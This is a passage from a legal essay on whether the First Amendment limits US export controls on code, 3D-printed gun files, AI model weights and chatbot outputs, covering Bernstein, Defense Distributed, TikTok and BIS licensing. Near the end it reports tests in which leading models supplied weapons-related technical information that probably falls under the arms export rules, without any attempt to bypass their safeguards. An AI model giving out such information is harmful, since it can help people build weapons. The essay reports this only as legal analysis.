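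For speech restrictions in general, judges choose between two tests. *Strict scrutiny* usually applies when the government targets speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and it usually loses. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies when the government's reason is unrelated to content. The government must then show an important interest, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. The courts in *Karn* and *Junger* both chose intermediate scrutiny. Even under that test, Martin noted, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it.

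### The gun files

In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department ordered it to take them down under the arms export rules. The company sued in 2015, and the following year the Fifth Circuit declined to block the order while the case went on. The court thought that, in the meantime, the security risk outweighed the company's interest, partly because nobody can recall a file from the internet. It did not decide the First Amendment question.

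The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued and won an injunction. When the government later moved control of the files to the Commerce Department, the states sued again. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that ECRA and the arms export statute barred their APA claims. The exemption therefore blocks APA claims by plaintiffs who want stricter export controls as well as by exporters who want looser ones.

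Defense Distributed kept publishing and went on to challenge a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give such files to people without a gun maker's license (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). It lost in February 2026, when the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive use or purpose.

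Krause rejected the comparison with sheet music because a score does nothing until someone performs it, whereas code can make a machine act. She noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even if doing so would be an excellent way to teach bank robbery. A court must instead look at what sort of code it is, who is sending it to whom, how they use it, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed said almost nothing about this in its complaint and turned down a chance to add details, so the court did not rule that printable gun files are unprotected.

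The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond, Edwards (2026) reported in late September in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The justices rarely take a case without requesting a response, but they also turn down many cases after requesting one.

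### Security and speech in the TikTok case

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how the Supreme Court would treat a security argument. Congress had made it illegal for American companies to distribute or host TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's goal of keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users had nothing to do with what those users said.

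The government also argued that China might secretly shape what Americans saw, which was a concern about content. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone, and it gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with the data. The D.C. Circuit had earlier upheld the same law while assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so a law can survive even that test in a security case.

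BIS could rely on *TikTok* for deference to its forecasts, but it would be in a weaker position than Congress was. Elected legislators wrote the TikTok law after years of public debate, named the company, and gave it a direct route to the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court also based its decision on the public record and did not use the classified evidence the government had filed. That gives a developer some reason to insist on public evidence, although *TikTok* doesn't bar BIS from showing judges secret evidence in private.

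### Whether weights are expression

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people learn little by reading a model's weights, unlike source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other. In his view, weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law restricting weights would target them "because of what they do". The Third Circuit's opinion also supports this position because it compared code to navigational charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as tools.

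The opposing argument starts from the enormous amount of human writing used to train language models. Another essay in Lawfare contends that these models, as "models of expressive activity", have a claim to be pure speech themselves, though it concedes that this is contestable. Being built from speech may not be enough to protect them, since a court would not strike down a fire code because it applied to a library.

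The free-speech argument is stronger when it is based on how researchers use weights. Some study a model's internal workings and publish weights so that others can repeat the experiment, much as Bernstein wanted colleagues to test his code. Weights are harder to read than source code, but people use software to extract findings from them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit protected even machine-readable code when one programmer sends it to another, because it can convey information to a person who understands it.

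Under the Third Circuit's approach, the First Amendment would probably not protect model weights as a category, but it might protect particular releases. A university group that posts a small model alongside a paper about how the model represents grammar has a decent claim. A company that posts a chatbot for customers to run has a weaker one, unless it can show what it is communicating and to whom. Defense Distributed lost because it did not provide those details, so a developer would be wise to include them in its complaint.

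Which test a court applies could depend on how BIS defines the controlled models. ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's entry for closed weights, depended on the amount of computing used in training, regardless of content. A control on models that can explain how to break into a power grid would fit the danger more closely. But it would single out models for what they can tell people, so a developer could argue for strict scrutiny. The government would answer that it is regulating an ability, not a message. That answer is reasonable for a model that carries out attacks by itself, but less convincing for one that only describes them.

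### Publishing, shipping and renting

If a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download, study and criticize them. A license requirement for publishing weights would closely resemble the one in *Bernstein*. It would also be hard to limit to foreigners. BIS would have to treat an ordinary public download page as an export, as the encryption rules did in *Junger*, so Americans would lose access along with everyone else.

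Sending closed weights to a company's own data center in another country is much closer to ordinary trade. The developer is keeping the file secret, so it can hardly claim to be addressing the public. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer who had tried to send technical data on naval technology to China, and rejected his free-speech defense. A court would probably also reject that defense from a developer who sent closed weights to Shanghai without a license.

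A customer that buys access to a model, like Legion LegalTech, never receives the weights, so a speech claim about access has to depend on the questions the customer sends and the answers it gets back.

If BIS required a license to publish the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, and a court applied intermediate scrutiny, judges would readily accept that stopping such attacks is important. They would find it harder to decide whether the rule would help. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on models that give adversaries something new from controls on any model with a sensitive ability. The first kind is much easier to defend in a speech case. BIS would struggle to show that suppressing an American model directly reduces the harm if a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally capable one. If the American model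 is well ahead, BIS would have a strong case, because a published model can't be taken back.

Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that the Court's decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. That seems right for a general license requirement, but the government probably has more room to impose a short delay on one unusually dangerous model.

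### The exclusion for published information

The question does not arise for now, because the EAR generally do not cover published information and software. Material counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website.

One reason for the exclusion is practical, since a license requirement can't keep a foreign government from reading what is on the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about weights, which developers no longer control once they publish them. The other reason is the First Amendment. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

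BIS has made an exception to the exclusion since 2020, requiring a license to post certain gun files online if they are ready to go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Weights are also ready to use for anyone with the right hardware, so BIS could cite this rule as a template for controlling them. No court has decided whether the gun-file rule is constitutional.

BIS created the exclusion by regulation, and ECRA would let it remove published weights from the exclusion without taking comments first. The main legal protection for open models is therefore the prospect of a First Amendment lawsuit. A developer could not count on winning one, because *Bernstein* was withdrawn and the Third Circuit is skeptical, although *The Open Weight Paradox* treats constitutional protection for code as a real barrier to controlling published weights.

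### A licensing system with safeguards

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Such a system could survive if courts later held that some weights are speech. If they held that none are, the protections would have done the government little harm beyond slowing it down somewhat.

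If *Freedman* is the guide, the protections would be published standards, a short deadline, a prompt ruling by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. ECRA's system has none of these in full. BIS's regulations still require it to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, the same arrangement that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. A developer refused permission could bring a constitutional claim, but it would have to start the lawsuit itself and wait for a ruling.

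Secrecy makes this worse, because license applications are confidential and is-informed letters are private, so a developer may have no way to learn whether officials let a rival publish a similar model. The administration's wider framework for AI models has the same problem. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered. Confidentiality normally protects an exporter's trade secrets, but a developer about to publish its weights has few left to protect.

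The government could reply that it does not need every *Freedman* safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for park events did not have to follow *Freedman*, because officials were not judging what anyone would say. But the Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review. If weights are speech, a license to publish them would need at least those two protections.

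BIS could set the standards and the deadline by regulation, but only a statute can give courts jurisdiction, as BIS itself said in 2010. Congress could copy the procurement law that let Anthropic petition the D.C. Circuit directly, though that route may still be too slow. The court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's petition after agreeing to expedite it, and a new model may no longer be worth publishing after that long. A much shorter deadline is also risky, because a judge who wrongly allows a release can't undo it.

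### What the models write

A model's answers raise different questions, and a court could protect them without protecting the weights, or the other way around.

Some AI model answers may already need an export license. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers for technical information about weapons. Every model gave information that probably falls under the arms export rules in at least one category, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct. Just Security doubts that the exclusion for published information covers all such answers, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not available to the public.

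*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that a chatbot's words are nobody's speech because it can produce almost anything, including ideas that neither its developer nor its user ever had. Even on that view, the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak.

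The right to receive information is the more promising argument against an export control because it doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot is a speaker. It works best for people in the United States. The Supreme Court has said that foreigners abroad have no constitutional rights, so a Canadian developer in Toronto could not invoke this one. But the Court recognized in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States do have free-speech rights. The June order also covered them, and a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco would have had a better claim against it than her colleagues in Canada.
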